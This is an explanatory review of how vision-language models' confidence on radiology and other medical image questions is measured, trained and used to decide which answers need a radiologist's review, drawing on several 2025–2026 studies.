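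Qwen2.5-VL-72B was better calibrated on the types of image where it was more accurate, and its error detection was better there too. Its calibration was best on MRI and worst on endoscopy and tissue slides, where the ECE was about 0.40. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that was 73% confident about everything would have a 4-point gap between confidence and accuracy where it was right 69% of the time, and a 40-point gap where it was right a third of the time. Across the other models, ECE had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

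The clearest sign that confidence doesn't respond to the evidence comes from the questions where Fazla and colleagues replaced the right answer with "None of the options is correct". GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy fell by 12.3 points and the ECE of its letter probability rose by 12.0. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell by 32.7 points and the ECE rose by 33.2. When confidence stays the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by the full drop in accuracy, as happened with Model A at the chest clinic. A model that checked each option against the image should have found none of them convincing. But exam questions nearly always include the right answer, so these results may reflect a habit learned from exams more than a failure to use the image.

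### Stated confidence against agreement

Most of those models are open. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's teaching website. Each model received each case 20 times and was asked for an answer and a confidence percentage.

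They then compared several scores for each case. One is the average confidence the model stated for its most common answer. Another measures agreement as $1-H/\log_2 5$, where $H$ is the entropy of the 20 answers over the five options. It is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they are spread evenly. A combined score multiplies an answer's share of the 20 by its average stated confidence, so an answer that appears 12 times with an average confidence of 80% gets 48%.

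The table gives the Brier scores. The "constant" column, calculated from the accuracy, shows the score the model would get if its confidence always equaled its average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy of most common answer | Constant | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.200 | 0.243 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.191 | 0.185 |
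| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 0.247 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.249 | 0.436 | 0.397 | 0.368 |

Stated confidence did worse than the constant for all four models. Agreement and the combined score beat the constant for the two most accurate models, though with 94 cases the confidence intervals are wide enough to include the constant's score.

Confidence can be informative even when its Brier score is poor. The confidence Claude stated with its first answer had an AUROC of 0.706 for telling right answers from wrong ones, slightly above the 0.671 for agreement. Its Brier score was 0.339, worse than the 0.250 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored. Claude's stated confidence ranked its answers reasonably well but was far too high.

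Han and colleagues favor the combined score, which had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, including 0.826 for Gemini against 0.779 for agreement. But the intervals overlap heavily, and they designed and tested the score on the same cases. The score also has a built-in advantage in calibration, because multiplying two numbers below one gives a smaller number, and almost any reduction in an overconfident model's confidence will improve its ECE.

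The prompts included the patient's age, sex and main complaint or history, and Han and colleagues didn't test the models without the images. Some of the resolution may therefore come from the text, as it does for Model C. The method is also slow. About ten repeats gave stable results, but ten runs of GPT-5 averaged 16 minutes per case.

Stated confidence was worse in earlier models. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 on 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images but was correct for only 54.6% of the patients. It behaved like Model A, but with the wrong constant. Changing every 90 to 55 would have removed nearly all the calibration error on this test set without helping any of the children. GPT-4o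 was more confident on average when it was wrong (65.4) than when it was right (56.1).

Haupt and colleagues also combined each answer and its confidence into a single score for how likely a fracture was. For all three models, the AUROC for detecting fractures was between 0.49 and 0.52. A conventional image classifier trained on the same collection reached 0.905. The models' answers alone were close to chance, so there was little diagnostic accuracy for their confidence to reflect.

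Some, but not all, newer models vary their stated confidence more usefully. In the ultrasound study, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models, but the confidence it stated with its first answer had an AUROC of only 0.53.

### Models that reason with images

The best calibration results for stated confidence come from a 2025 comparison on general questions. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* found lower ECEs in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can work with the image as they reason, for example by zooming in, than in models that reason only in text or don't reason at length. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, o3 had an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.245 for o1, which reasons only in text, and 0.321 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length. Accuracy was similar for o3 (73.7%) and o1 (70.4%).

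A model can get a low ECE by stating the same well-chosen confidence for every question, but o3 can't have done so. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so o3's average confidence on MMMU-Pro must have been at least 69%. On a harder set of questions about videos, it was right 41.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.092, so its average confidence there was at most 51%. ECE can't show whether o3's confidence fell because of what it saw or because the questions sounded difficult.

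Reasoning with images may not be the cause either. Only two models did this, o3 and o4-mini, both from the same company. On MMMU-Pro, o4-mini's ECE was 0.174, nearly four times o3's. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, o3's ECE rose to 0.242.

The same study gave models identical problems as text and as images, such as an equation and its graph. Most models were better calibrated on the text. GPT-4.1's ECE on the math problems was 0.007 with text and 0.111 with images. Much of this gap probably reflects how easy the text versions were, since a model that is always sure and nearly always right has an ECE close to zero. The researchers also tried asking models first for their confidence in what they saw and then for their overall confidence, and report that this improved calibration more than other prompts did. None of the question sets focused on radiology, and all of these models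 are now old.

### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Claude's stated confidence in the ultrasound study was too high, but it tended to be higher for correct answers and so ranked them fairly well. Rescaling can fix this kind of error. Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw confidence to accuracy, to open VLMs on three sets of radiology questions. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions fell from 0.419 to 0.042, far lower than any prompt change achieved.

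That figure makes the result look a little better than it is. When a model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%, most bins are almost empty. Byun and colleagues prefer bins with equal numbers of answers, and by that measure the error fell from 0.418 to 0.100.

Because the curve keeps the answers in the same order, AUROC doesn't change. A hospital that always refers the least confident fifth of cases to a radiologist would also still refer the same cases. InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on closed questions had an AUROC of 0.522 before and after the curve was applied. Since that confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, a curve can at best flatten it toward the model's average accuracy, which produces another Model A.

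Rescaling a model's confidence would reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) just as well if the model had no image. Without the image, the open models that Wu and colleagues tested with yes/no questions had an average confidence of 0.790 and an accuracy of 0.544. A curve fitted to those answers would bring the average confidence down to about 0.54 and the ECE close to zero. If a vendor reports a low ECE after rescaling, a buyer can conclude that the curve was fitted properly, but not that the model uses the image.

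Fitting a separate curve for each type of scan is an exception to the rule about ranking. If the model is worse at tissue slides than at MRI, answers about slides would drop below answers about MRI, which can raise the overall AUROC. But this improvement comes from knowing the type of scan, and the order within each type stays the same.

To change the order within a type, the calibration needs new information about each case. Byun and colleagues added Liao and colleagues' measure of how a model's answers change when the image gets noisier. If $c$ is the raw confidence and $h$ is this score, where a higher value suggests that the answer doesn't rest on the image, the new confidence is

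$$s=\sigma(a\,c+b\,h+d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ come from labeled cases. In all 160 fits, $b$ was zero or negative, so a high score never raised the confidence. Across eight models, AUROC improved by an average of 5.3 points, and for stated confidence on open-ended questions it improved by 10.1 points.

That larger gain may come as much from repeated sampling as from the image. The noise score uses 20 extra answers, and a single stated confidence usually improves when calibration can also use 20 samples. A better test starts with confidence that already comes from repeated answers. On open-ended questions, adding the noise score to that confidence raised AUROC from 0.643 to 0.750 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 0.764 to 0.789 for InternVL3-8B and from 0.706 to 0.725 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Sensitivity to the image therefore seems to add something,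 but how much depends on the model.

On closed questions, the noise score helped some models and not others. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" worked better, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from the image. The method gained most of its benefit from 10 to 25 labeled cases, and more than 200 added little. A single department could collect enough cases, but would need new ones if its mix of patients changed.

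### Testing confidence against the image

Xie and colleagues propose the counterfactual confidence grounding AUC (CCG-AUC) to measure whether a model's confidence depends on the image, which neither ECE nor AUROC shows. They pair each question with a second real image for which the correct answer is different, and keep only the pairs where the model is right about the original and wrong about the replacement. Each pair scores 1 if the model's confidence is lower for the replacement, 0 if it is higher and 0.5 if it is the same. The CCG-AUC is the average of these scores.

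Using real images avoids the objection that a model has never learned to handle blank ones. Because the question stays the same, a model can't do well by being less confident about questions that sound hard. Models A and C would both score exactly 0.5, because nothing they base their confidence on has changed.

Model B would score 0.5 too. On a yes/no question, the correct answer flips when the image changes, so a model can go from right to wrong only by giving the same answer both times. The measure therefore counts only the pairs where the model missed the change. Whenever Model B misses an effusion, it gives the film the same 2.2% it gives a clear film, so every pair is a tie. A CCG-AUC well above 0.5 is good evidence that the image affects the confidence, but a score of 0.5 doesn't show that the model ignores the image. The measure also counts only the direction of the change in confidence,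 so a drop from 95.1% to 95.0% counts as much as a drop from 95% to 20%.

Comparing the two films in every pair would distinguish the models. When a film with an effusion replaces one without, and the request form stays the same, Models A and C give both films the same probability. Model B gives the film with the effusion a higher probability in 78% of pairs and ties in most of the rest, for a score of 0.89. Lotfinia and colleagues used a comparison of this kind on real chest X-rays and found 66% to 76% for image-using systems.

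## Can models be trained to state confidence that reflects what they see?

Rescaling a model's confidence after training can't make it depend on the image. Further training might, because it can change what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Several groups tried this in 2026, and calibration improved in nearly all their experiments. There is less evidence that the confidence came to reflect the image, because some methods never use the image as a target and few tests change the image.

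### Adding confidence to the reward

A reward based only on correctness ignores stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes a simple repair for language models, which subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. For the hazy films on which "effusion" is right 60% of the time, the expected reward for that answer is $0.6-0.6(1-c)^2-0.4c^2$. This is highest at $c=0.6$, the calibrated value.

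Nothing in this formula refers to the image. A model that learned the 60% from the base rate, without using any of the films, would earn the same reward as one that based it on haze in them. Training can also fail to reach the calibrated value. When Xie and colleagues used this reward to train two small models on SLAKE, both gave only 0% or 100% confidence on the test questions in the run they audited.

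### Two scores instead of one

VL-Calibration, the method that Xiao and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps the Brier penalty and adds a term that depends on the image. The model describes the image, reasons from the description and gives an answer. It then states two scores from 0 to 10, a visual confidence for the description and a reasoning confidence for the rest. The software divides both by 10 and takes their harmonic mean:

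$$\Phi=\frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v+c_r}$$

If visual confidence is 0.3 and reasoning confidence is 0.9, their harmonic mean is $0.54/1.2=0.45$. An ordinary average would give 0.6, which is too high for an answer that rests on a doubtful reading of the image. When Xiao and colleagues trained with the ordinary average instead, the final ECE was 0.145, compared with 0.098 for the harmonic mean.

Even 0.45 would be too high if the two scores were probabilities. If the description is right 30% of the time, and the conclusion is right 90% of the time given a correct description, the answer will be right about 27% of the time (assuming a misreading always leads to a wrong answer). Training rewards a combined score that matches accuracy, so with the visual score at 0.3, the reasoning score would have to fall to about 0.25 to bring the combined score down to 0.27, even though the reasoning is sound. A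 doctor therefore shouldn't read the two scores as the probabilities that the description and the reasoning are correct.

### A target for visual confidence

An answer key shows whether the answer is right but not whether the description is. Xiao and colleagues fill this gap with a visual certainty score, which needs no labels. After the model has written its description, the software hides a random 80% of the image patches and recalculates the probabilities for the same text. $D$ is the average shift in the probabilities, measured as a KL divergence, and $H$ is the average entropy of the description's tokens with the full image. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

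$$S=\ln D-\ln H$$

A description with a shift of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.25 scores 0.69, and one with a shift of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.5 scores −1.61. The software then converts each score to a target $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the others in the same training batch. If the batch averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the two targets are 0.77 and 0.25. A description with an average score always gets 0.5, however well the model reads images in general, so the target only ranks descriptions against each other.

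The full reward has three terms:

$$R=z-2(\Phi-z)^2-0.4(c_v-\tilde S)^2$$

The first rewards a right answer, the second penalizes a combined confidence that doesn't match the outcome, and the third penalizes a visual confidence that differs from the target. Suppose the answer is wrong, the target is 0.25, and the other confidence score is 0.9. A visual confidence of 0.3 then earns −0.41, while one of 0.9 earns −1.79. A reward for correctness alone would be zero in both cases. For responses that training is discouraging, a further adjustment strengthens the penalty by up to 10% for words in the description with low visual certainty and weakens it by up to 10% for words with high visual certainty.

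Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 visual reasoning questions. The table shows averages over thirteen benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for telling right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Trained with one confidence score and a Brier penalty | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |

Accuracy did not fall, although the simpler method also produced most of the gain. The benchmarks are general, mainly covering geometry, charts, logic puzzles and everyday photographs, and none is radiological. On MMMU-Pro, the set of college-level questions, ECE fell only from 0.474 to 0.335.

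Splitting the confidence in two lowered the ECE only slightly by itself, from 0.167 to 0.164. Adding the visual certainty target lowered it to 0.121, and the word-level adjustment accounts for the rest of the improvement. But a target based only on the entropy of the description reached 0.119 without any masking, so the improvement in calibration at this step did not require measuring how much the description depends on the image. Masking did raise the AUROC, from 0.723 to 0.751, and it kept the entropy from collapsing during training.

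### Using an image and reading it correctly

Suppose a model confidently mistakes the left side of a chest X-ray for the right. Its entropy is low because it is confident, and hiding most of the image shifts the probabilities because its description depends on the image. The visual certainty score will therefore be high even though the description is wrong. Sensitivity to masking shows that the image influenced the description, but the model may still have misread the image.

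Xiao and colleagues tested the score by having the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B describe 1,500 images and asking Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether each description was correct. The score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the alternatives they tried. An incorrect description would still outscore a correct one about a quarter of the time. The judge is another VLM, which may overlook the same details. The test also used descriptions from before training, and training can change how a model writes and therefore what the score measures.

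They also labeled responses to 1,000 problems by hand. The untrained model gave high visual confidence whether or not it had read the image correctly, while the trained model gave noticeably lower confidence when it had misread it. They show this result only in a graph, without summary figures. In a separate review of 1,000 cases, they took the trained model's wrong answers with a combined confidence above 0.40 and sorted them by cause. The largest group was visual hallucination, the kind of error the objection predicts, in which the model confidently reported details that were absent or that it had misperceived. The score is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether the model has read the image correctly.

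### Removing the image, then the description

Xiao and colleagues tested confidence with the image removed, using DynaMath, a set of visual math problems. Average confidence fell from 0.926 to 0.698 in the untrained model, from 0.937 to 0.532 in the model trained with a single score, and from 0.834 to 0.218 with VL-Calibration. The reward never scored confidence on a question without its image, so the model did not simply memorize this response. However, the paper doesn't report accuracy without the images, so it isn't clear that 0.218 is the right level. It is also much easier for a model to detect that an image is missing than that it has misread one.

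Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, kept the image the same, replaced the model's own description with a different one, and measured how far the distribution over confidence scores moved. With VL-Calibration on the 4-billion-parameter model, it hardly moved in 82% to 90% of comparisons, against about 40% for the untrained model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 70% to 79% with VL-Calibration and 64% to 73% for the untrained model. This test has a weakness, because two different descriptions can be equally good, in which case the confidence shouldn't change.

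A stricter test used pairs of responses that differed by one planted error, such as a wrong count in the description, a faulty step in the reasoning or a wrong answer. The 4-billion-parameter VL-Calibration model was on average only 5.3 points more confident in the correct version, slightly less than the 5.9 points before training. Errors in the description affected its confidence least. The model was judging text written by other models, but a visual confidence score should still drop when the description contradicts the picture.

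Yang and colleagues also had the models generate their confidence from the question and image alone, with the entire response hidden. Confidence fell by 4 to 8 points in the untrained models and rose by 1 to 2 points with VL-Calibration. More than half of the VL-Calibration responses contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but the confidence measured just afterwards was not systematically lower, so the hedges and the number can disagree within a single response.

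These results don't show that the stated confidence is independent of the image, which the model had throughout. A model could estimate its chance of success from the image and the question, and state that estimate regardless of the description it then writes. The estimate could still be well calibrated, but a doctor couldn't use it to tell whether the particular description on the screen is correct, which is what a separate visual confidence is supposed to show.

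VL-Calibration did less well on medical images. Xie and colleagues retrained it on SLAKE, using Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. Accuracy reached 59.1% and 58.7%, compared with 63.9% and 67.7% when they rewarded the models only for correct answers. Shorter training may explain some of this loss, since Xie and colleagues made three passes over the data and Xiao and colleagues made fifteen. Expected calibration error was 0.18 and 0.09 on SLAKE but 0.31 and 0.26 on six other medical datasets.

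On SLAKE, VL-Calibration's confidence responded only weakly when another patient's image made the answer wrong. Its CCG-AUC scores were 0.55 and 0.61, where 0.5 means no consistent response.

### Reading confidence from a frozen model

Xie and colleagues' own method, DualRead, estimates confidence from the model's hidden states instead of asking the model to state it. They first train the model on SLAKE to answer correctly, then freeze it. After the model answers a question, the software runs the image, question and response through it once more and records its hidden states. Small classifiers use these states to predict whether the answer is right. These classifiers detected errors on SLAKE with an AUROC of 0.95.

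One classifier uses the state just before the response begins, when the model has processed the image and question but written nothing. A second uses the state after the answer is complete. A third adjusts the second one's prediction using the states at the visual tokens, giving more weight to the tokens whose states most resemble those of the answer. The software rescales the early and late predictions separately, then averages their log-odds:

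$$p=\sigma\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{p_{\text{post}}}{1-p_{\text{post}}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An early prediction of 90% and a late one of 30% combine to about 66%.

The classifiers' only training signal is whether the model's answer is correct. They receive information about the image as input, but no training example pairs a changed image with the appropriate confidence. The model's answers stay the same, so its accuracy can't fall.

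The confidence responds to the image on SLAKE. Its CCG-AUC was 0.78 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.82 for MedGemma, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for the confidence the same models stated. When Xie and colleagues counted only pairs in which the model gave the same answer to both images, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. They tested about 110 swaps per model, or 75 under the stricter rule. The special treatment of the visual tokens may not be essential, since a simpler classifier that reads one hidden state from the middle of the network scored 0.81 for MedGemma. This is probably because the hidden states already mix image and text.

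DualRead detected errors much less well on the six outside datasets, where the simpler classifier did slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.69 against DualRead's 0.67 and 0.65. The CCG-AUC dropped to about 0.63 for both models and varied widely between training runs. Calibration also got worse. The ECE for Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 0.03 on SLAKE to an average of 0.22 elsewhere. For MedGemma, it rose from 0.04 on SLAKE to 0.14 on VQA-RAD and 0.38 on OmniMedVQA, a large collection that covers many types of scan.

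Some of the remaining ranking ability comes from the type of question. On VQA-RAD, the Qwen model answered 64% of closed questions correctly but only 16% of open ones. The AUROC was 0.73 for all questions together, 0.64 among closed questions and 0.55 among open ones. Much of the overall AUROC therefore reflects the greater difficulty of open questions, which is clear without seeing the scan.

These outside datasets differ from SLAKE in question format and image type as well as source, so they are not a clean test of the same task at another hospital. Xie and colleagues did not test the method's confidence with the image removed. They argue that blank images are artificial and that swapping in real ones is a better test. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, so a hospital couldn't add it to a commercial model it uses over the internet.

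### Training on black images

Senoglu and colleagues train a model's stated confidence directly, using questions with and without the original image. Their method, published in June 2026, presents each multiple-choice question in four versions, which pair either the original image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. In the altered list, the options are reordered and the wrong ones come from other questions of the same type. Before training, the model answers each version ten times, and its share of right answers becomes the target for its stated confidence.

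The loss combines four terms. A Brier term pulls the confidence toward the target, and an anchor term pulls it toward 50% so that it doesn't collapse to an extreme. A third term limits how far the model's answers can drift from those of the original model. The fourth, the alignment term, compares two versions of a question:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\bigl[(c_j-c_k)-(a_j-a_k)\bigr]^2$$

Here $c$ is the confidence and $a$ is the share of correct answers, each measured for versions $j$ and $k$. Suppose a model answers correctly eight times out of ten with the image and three times out of ten with a black image. If its confidence only drops from 90% to 85%, the loss is $(0.05-0.5)^2\approx0.20$. If it drops from 80% to 30%, the loss is zero. The loss makes confidence depend on how much the image helped with that question, and it allows for questions the model can answer from the text.

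They trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA and tested them on new questions from there and on two other collections.

| Model and test set | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 | 70.5% → 80.5% |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 45.5% → 46.3% |
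| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 | 23.8% → 23.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.567 → 0.884 | 58.7% → 66.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.517 → 0.703 | 48.8% → 49.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.501 → 0.487 | 19.8% → 19.4% |

Accuracy held up, but only because of the term that protects the answers. Without it, MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA fell to 31.3%.

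MedGemma's ECE on OmniMedVQA got worse because the model went from overconfident to underconfident. The anchor term had four times the weight of the Brier term. On their own, these two terms are optimized at a confidence of $0.4+0.2a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy on a question, so a question it always answers correctly would get only 60%. The alignment term spreads the values out, but confidence still averaged only 72% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones, while the model was right 80.5% of the time. A simple rescaling could probably fix this, since the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones well.

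The AUROC of 0.926 is high largely because the model was trained and tested on the same collection, OmniMedVQA. When Senoglu and colleagues trained MedGemma on PMC-VQA instead, the AUROC on the same OmniMedVQA test questions was 0.728. On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions, confidence was useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, both before and after training. ECE fell there only because the models became less confident about everything. If MedGemma had stated 20% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been even lower, about 0.03.

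Removing the alignment term cut MedGemma's AUROC from 0.926 to 0.736 on OmniMedVQA and from 0.640 to 0.562 on PMC-VQA. Qwen2-VL's AUROC fell less, by 3 to 5 points. Comparing versions of a question therefore seems to help. But the term covers both the black images and the altered options, and no experiment separates the two, so the improvement could come mostly from the options.

Senoglu and colleagues do not report how confident the trained models are when held-out questions are paired with black images. This is surprising, because the training targets that behavior and the test would be easy to run. They didn't swap in other patients' images either. The outside collections do test transfer, but PMC-VQA consists of figures from journal articles and MedXpertQA of exam-style questions, so neither represents another hospital's routine scans.

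Cui and colleagues use a related approach on general images, training confidence on pairs of clean and corrupted pictures. Their eight kinds of corruption damage the whole picture, so the training doesn't single out the part the answer depends on.

### Confidence in a drafted report

A report contains many claims and can be partly right, so it needs a different measure of correctness. ConRad, the method in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (March 2026), uses GREEN, a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives after comparing a draft with the radiologist's report. MedGemma-4B receives all the chest X-rays from an examination and the reason for it, writes the findings, and then states a confidence from 0 to 10. If $s$ is the GREEN score and $p$ the confidence divided by 10, the reward is

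$$R=100\,\bigl[s\ln p+(1-s)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

which is highest when $p=s$. For a draft that scores 0.25, a confidence of 25% would earn −56 and a confidence of 90% earns −175. The logarithmic rule follows earlier work by the same group. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used it to train language models on factual questions.

To avoid changing the reports, the training updates the model only through the confidence tokens. The average GREEN score was 0.257 before training and 0.252 after. But asking for a confidence score at all lowered the GREEN score, which was 0.283 when the same model only had to write the report.

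For whole reports on MIMIC-CXR, ConRad lowered ECE from 0.642 to 0.106 and raised the correlation between confidence and GREEN score from 0.14 to 0.43. The correlation is the more impressive result because it shows that ConRad learned something about which drafts are better. A model can get a low ECE without learning this. Because the average GREEN score was 0.25, writing "3" after every report would give an ECE of about 0.05, half of ConRad's. Training the model to copy the GREEN scores directly gave a correlation of only 0.16.

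In the finer-grained setting, the model states a confidence after every sentence, and the target is whether the radiologist's report supports that sentence. ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239 and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. The reports supported only 42% of the sentences, so always writing "4" (40%) would have given an ECE of about 0.02. The model was still overconfident about the 2,106 sentences to which it gave a confidence of 80% or more, since the reports supported only 56% of them. Some of the unsupported sentences may be correct, because radiologists leave things out of reports.

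ConRad is the only one of these methods tested on the same task at other hospitals. On IU X-ray, an Indiana collection not used in training, ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.034. The paper gives no correlation for that collection, so the improvement might mean only that ConRad's usual level of confidence was close to the average score there. Three raters also judged 50 reports sentence by sentence. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the model's confidence rose from 0.07 before training to 0.27 after. With 50 reports, the uncertainty range around 0.27 is roughly zero to 0.5.

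ConRad trains confidence against the reference report alone, and its evaluation includes no test with the X-ray removed, blanked or swapped. The model states its confidence after writing the text, so it could learn, for example, that drafts listing several abnormalities tend to score worse than drafts describing a normal chest. Its confidence would then correlate with report quality without any further use of the image. The published results don't show whether the model is doing this or is less confident because the X-ray is hard to read.

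## How should radiologists and hospitals act on a model's confidence?

A hospital that uses one of these models has to decide which answers a radiologist must check. The decision depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, so 95% confidence may be enough for one question and far too low for another.

### When is it worth skipping a review?

Suppose that missing an effusion is 50 times as bad as having a radiologist review the film, counting both money and harm to the patient. If $p$ is the chance that a "no effusion" answer is wrong, skipping the review has an expected loss of $50p$, compared with 1 for doing the review. Skipping is better only when $50p<1$, or $p$ is below 2%.

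Suppose an unreviewed error does 50 times as much harm as a review. An answer of "No effusion, 99%" implies a 1% chance of error, so it passes without review. If that figure is accurate, skipping the review does half as much harm on average as doing it. But if one in ten such answers is wrong, skipping does five times as much harm as reviewing.

A model's stated confidence can be accurate at one hospital but not at another. If the odds of an effusion are six times as high at a chest clinic, a 1% that was well calibrated at the original hospital corresponds to an actual probability of almost 6% at the clinic. The expected cost of skipping review is then nearly three times the cost of reviewing.

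This calculation assumes that radiologists catch every effusion the model missed. If they catch only 80%, a review prevents less harm and the limit rises to $1/(50\times0.8)=2.5\%$.

Whole examinations need a much stricter standard than single questions, because one review covers every finding at once. If $p_i$ is the chance that the model misses finding $i$ and $L_i$ is the cost of that miss, measured in reviews, the examination can skip the reader only when

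$$\sum_i p_iL_i<1$$

If there are 14 possible findings, the chance of missing each is 1%, and a miss is 50 times as bad as doing a review, then each answer would pass the 2% test by itself. But the expected harm of skipping the review would be 14 × 0.01 × 50 = 7 times the burden of doing it.

### What a certified threshold promises

A hospital can check a model's stated confidence against its own cases with known answers, measuring how often the model is wrong above a given confidence. Trying many thresholds and keeping the lowest one with few enough errors tends to select a threshold whose error rate was low by chance on those cases. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested this method with five general-purpose open VLMs on three sets of medical questions, aiming for at most 20% errors among the accepted answers. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20%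 in 409 of 778 trials.

A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test guards against choosing a threshold that did well by luck. In the version that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used, the software tries 100 thresholds and counts the accepted answers and the errors at each. It then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate at each threshold, set so that there is at most a 5% chance that any of the 100 limits is too low. The procedure certifies the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the hospital's tolerance, or none if no threshold qualifies. In 1 of 210 trials, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% at the certified threshold.

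Stricter tolerances need more labeled cases. Even if the model makes no errors at all among $n$ accepted answers, certifying a tolerance $\tau$ this way requires

$$(1-\tau)^n\le\frac{0.05}{100}$$

The hospital needs 35 accepted answers, all correct, for a 20% tolerance, 149 for 5% and 377 for 2%. The study's bound is slightly more conservative, so it requires somewhat more. Any error raises the number further, and the hospital also has to label the rejected answers.

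The table shows what share of answers each model could give without review on SLAKE, the radiology question set, at a tolerance of 20%. Both result columns use about 1,000 labeled questions. In the "threshold only" column, all the labels went toward setting the threshold for an existing confidence score, and the figure shown is for the best of four. In the last column, half the labels went toward retraining one score on local questions.

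| Model | Accuracy | Accepted, threshold only | Accepted, retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 47.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.6% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 50.7% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining the confidence score isn't always the better use of labels. With only 500 labels, Qwen3-VL could answer 48.7% of questions using the existing score and 5.1% using the retrained one, because splitting the labels left too few to certify the threshold. On PATH-VQA, a set of pathology questions, no threshold on an existing score could be certified for any model, but retraining with 2,500 labels let Qwen3-VL answer up to 30.7%.

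These shares are less useful than they sound, because accepting answers with a 20% error rate makes sense only if a wrong answer is less than five times as bad as a review. At a tolerance of 10%, the procedure certified at most 26.9% of answers for any single model, and at 5% it certified none. The effusion example needs a tolerance of 2%. The models tested were small and open. A stronger model might do better, but a hospital would have to certify it separately.

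The guarantee also covers only questions that resemble the labeled ones. SLAKE has almost 12 questions per image, and the test questions used images that also appeared in the labeled questions, whereas a hospital's next patient brings a new image. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted images instead of questions and required one threshold to work for all five models together, the share of accepted answers fell from 37.6% to 30.6% with the retrained score and from 6.8% to zero with the original.

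### The answers an average can hide

A certificate limits the average error rate over all accepted answers. Suppose the limit is 20% and the model has 1,000 accepted answers. For 800 of them, it uses the image and is wrong 10% of the time. For the other 200, it answers from the wording of the question and is wrong 60% of the time. The total is 80 plus 120 errors, or 20%, so the certificate holds even though a radiologist would not knowingly accept the second group. Raising the confidence threshold removes those 200 answers only if the model is less confident about them than about the rest.

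Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether confidence is lower when an answer does not depend on the image. They took 5,000 multiple-choice medical questions, replaced each image with three unrelated everyday photographs, and picked out the answers that never changed. These answers were 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the rest, so confidence should also have been 1.7 points lower. Of nine confidence scores, only the true-or-false self-check was significantly lower, by 1.4 points. None of the four scores trained on the models' hidden states was significantly lower, including one also trained to distinguish real images from blank ones, and two of the four were about 2 points higher.

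The accuracy gap was only 1.7 points, compared with 50 in the imaginary example. The experiment therefore shows that confidence fails to identify answers that don't depend on the image, but it didn't reveal many dangerous ones. The problem could be worse on yes/no questions, where a model can often guess the usual answer.

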